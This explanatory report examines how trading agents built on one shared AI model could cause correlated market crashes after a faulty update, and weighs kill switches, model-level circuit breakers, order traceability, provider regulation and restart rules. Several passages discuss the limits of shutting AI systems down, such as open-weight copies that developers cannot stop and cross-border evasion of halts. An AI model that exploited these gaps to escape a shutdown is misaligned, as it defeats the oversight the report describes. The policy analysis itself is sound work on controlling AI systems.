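Suppose forty firms run trading agents on the same model, and its provider releases a faulty update. Each firm can stop only its own agents. If each firm has a 90 per cent chance of doing so within ten minutes, independently of the others, about four will still be trading after ten minutes. The chance that all forty will have stopped is 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰).

A market could probably cope with four faulty firms. A bigger worry is that the firms' limits might not trigger at all. Suppose each of forty firms may sell up to $50 million of shares a minute, and the faulty model makes each sell $30 million in one minute. Every firm stays well within its limit, but together they sell $1.2 billion. If each had instead bought or sold $30 million at random, the net total would typically have been about $190 million.

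Regulators could not solve this by tightening the limits alone. Keeping forty identical firms below $190 million in total would require limiting each to less than $5 million, which would block much of their ordinary trading.

Firms may also know too little about the model to recognise the fault. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that suppliers often change their products at short notice and give firms little control over the changes. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 24 per cent of firms in a recent UK survey said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. After a faulty update, many of the forty might be waiting for the same supplier to tell them what was wrong.

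### A question from the Bank of England

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden said simulations could explore several safeguards, including building public policy aims into agents' goals. They could also examine whether markets need a wider control, something like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not propose a rule, suggest a threshold or say who would operate the control.

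Her wording could cover either a market-wide halt or a kill switch for agents on the faulty model. Only the kill switch would let buyers who use other models, or no model, keep trading, and continued trading by such buyers helped in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism and pointed to the Bank's work on scenarios and on simulations of when trading agents might herd, which now include Project Logos.

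*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for such a switch. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which Bailey chairs, was more cautious in November. It judged that "the adequacy of system-level safeguards would need to be assessed" as agents gain autonomy and speed, according to the Bank's record of the meeting.

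### Objections from the AI Consortium

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, run the AI Consortium to discuss AI with people from banks, technology companies and universities. Its members discussed kill switches and circuit breakers in February 2026, before Breeden's speech. The minutes do not attribute views to individuals. Several members work for companies that a new control might affect, but their objections still deserve an answer.

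One concern is that AI agents may act on decisions so quickly that the usual methods of escalation and oversight cannot keep up. This is a strong argument against a kill switch that depends on a meeting. At Knight Capital's average pace, a ten-minute discussion would have added about $1.5 billion to its unwanted positions. Speed is less of a problem for automatic limits, because they check each order before it leaves the firm, however quickly the agent produced it.

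Members also worried that a kill switch could shut down something essential, for example by turning off a faulty system but also holding up payments across the financial system. How likely this is depends on where the switch is. An exchange can reject share orders from agents on a faulty model without stopping payments. But if the provider turns the model off, every bank that also uses it to check payments for fraud loses those checks, even if they were working properly.

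Other members asked whether AI-driven markets pose any new risk compared with earlier algorithmic trading. Much of the danger predates AI. Portfolio insurers followed similar formulas in 1987, and Knight's program traded out of control without AI. Members replied that AI operates at a different scale and does not always give the same answer to the same input. That inconsistency could make repairs harder, because an AI agent might behave well when its operator repeats the test. Knight's engineers could in principle have run the old function again and watched it fail.

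Another of the Consortium's working groups was more favourable to circuit breakers, saying that firms might need preset ones for particularly risky uses of AI. It also warned that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures even when firms use different models, which a breaker aimed at one model would miss.

### How many firms let agents trade

Very few UK firms have agents that could cause such a crash today. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results of a survey that the Bank and the FCA carried out for a report published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms surveyed, 105 answered detailed questions about agents.

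| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80 per cent |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46 per cent |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22 per cent |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2 per cent |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9 per cent of the firms expected that they would use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. The Financial Policy Committee similarly judged in November that the use of agents in functions important to the whole financial system still appeared limited.

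The firms reported these figures themselves, and the survey counted firms rather than the amount they trade, so one very large trading firm with autonomous agents would barely affect them. AI use in general is also growing, from 75 per cent of responding firms in 2024 to 86 per cent in this survey, though the two surveys covered different firms.

Human approval also gives limited protection against correlated selling. If traders at forty firms consult the same model about a troubled bank and all receive advice to sell, many may follow it. A kill switch for autonomous agents would not stop those sales, because people would be placing the orders.

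Agents that work for consumers could cause problems outside the trading firms. The committee noted that companies in other countries had launched such agents, and that some banks had restricted the agents' access to customers' accounts. Even agents that worked as intended could respond to the same news in the same way and move savings out of a bank faster than the bank or its regulators could react. A halt in share trading would not stop those withdrawals.

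### Finding the model behind an order

To stop only the agents that share a faulty model, an exchange or regulator would have to know which orders come from them. Current records do not show this. EU rules require a firm to be able to identify the trading algorithm responsible for each order, as well as the trader, desk or client. This identifies the firm's own program, but differently named programs at different firms may use the same foundation model.

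The Financial Policy Committee wants agents to be traceable, so that an investigator can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. It made this point about consumer agents in particular. A circuit breaker aimed at a model would also need the model's name and version. An extra code on each order could supply these, but the code would be hard to apply when an agent combines several models, or when one model summarises the news and an ordinary program makes the trade.

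Under new reporting requirements, UK authorities will know from 18 March 2027 which outside suppliers are important to each regulated firm. If a model fails, the authorities could use this information to find the firms they need to call. It will be less useful for blocking orders within seconds, because it won't identify which of a bank's orders came from a provider's model. A firm may also have to ask its software supplier which model a product uses.

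### Telling a fault from bad news

The trigger could be based on the combined orders of all agents that use the same model, which would catch the forty firms in the earlier example. Kohli's participation breaker uses a similar measure for AI agents as a group. No exchange or regulator has announced such a trigger for real markets.

Agents that share a model can all sell heavily without the model being faulty. Suppose they sell heavily on ten days a year because of bad news, and on one day every two years because of a fault. A breaker that measured only their orders would stop them 21 times in two years, and 20 of those halts would interrupt a reasonable response to the news. Frequent unnecessary halts would also encourage firms to find ways around the breaker.

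Comparing how agents on different models trade would help identify faults. If agents on one model are selling while agents on others are not, a fault is more likely. If all of them are selling, there may be real bad news, or a false story may have reached everyone. This comparison would have failed in most of Wang and Saxena's hoaxes, where three different models all sold. It also requires the codes that show which model is behind each order.

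### Reaching providers and foreign exchanges

Financial regulators can give orders to banks, brokers and exchanges, but a company that supplies an AI model is not normally any of these. The UK can reach such a company mainly through its critical third parties regime, which covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include, and regulators can then set rules for them and give them directions. The Treasury had chosen none by April 2026, when Breeden confirmed that AI providers could qualify, but it added five suppliers on 17 November.

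The regime was a response to the risk that a supplier might suddenly stop working. A circuit breaker would deliberately stop the supplier from working, even as the service might appear to be running normally. The Financial Policy Committee acknowledged that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

Providers may not be able to stop every copy either. Companies publish the weights of some models, so anyone can run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't shut those copies down. OpenAI's system for halting its own research models within 35 seconds works because OpenAI runs the computers they use.

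National borders cause a similar problem. If the London Stock Exchange blocked orders from a faulty model, agents using it could still sell related shares and futures in New York or Chicago. A model-level breaker would therefore require regulators to agree on who decides first and whether the others must follow. Markets within one country can coordinate halts, as US markets do through the market-wide breaker, but no comparable arrangement exists for an AI model used around the world.

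### Who takes over and when agents may return

Once the agents stop, someone must manage the investments they leave behind, especially for funds that have borrowed money. In November the Financial Policy Committee said all firms should have credible back-up arrangements for vital services, including the ability to move to a separate computer system. A separate system would help after a power cut or cyberattack, but after a fault in a model it would help only if it did not rely on the same model.

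If all forty firms switched to the same substitute from another company, they would still share a model, and they would probably have tested it less. A simpler program might be safer if it could only reduce risk or hold existing investments. Breeden raised the possibility in her speech of requiring important firms to have completely separate back-up systems, though she was discussing recovery from cyberattacks, not trading agents.

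Restarting is also harder than after an ordinary trading halt, which ends after a set time. A timed restart would bring the agents back whether or not anyone had repaired the model. The EU's repeat limit avoids this by requiring a person to turn the system back on, but that person works for one firm and may know little about the repair. The provider knows more but has a commercial reason to declare the problem solved. The Financial Policy Committee wants specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, to test AI models and their controls. No rule makes the institute, or anyone else, responsible for approving a model's return to the market.

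Whoever had that job could first test the repaired model on the information that caused the fault, without letting it send real orders. The firms could then return in stages. If each of the forty still had $30 million of shares to sell, restarting them all together would send $1.2 billion of orders to the market. Restarting four firms first would limit this to $120 million, and the other 36 would still be stopped if the repair turned out to have failed.
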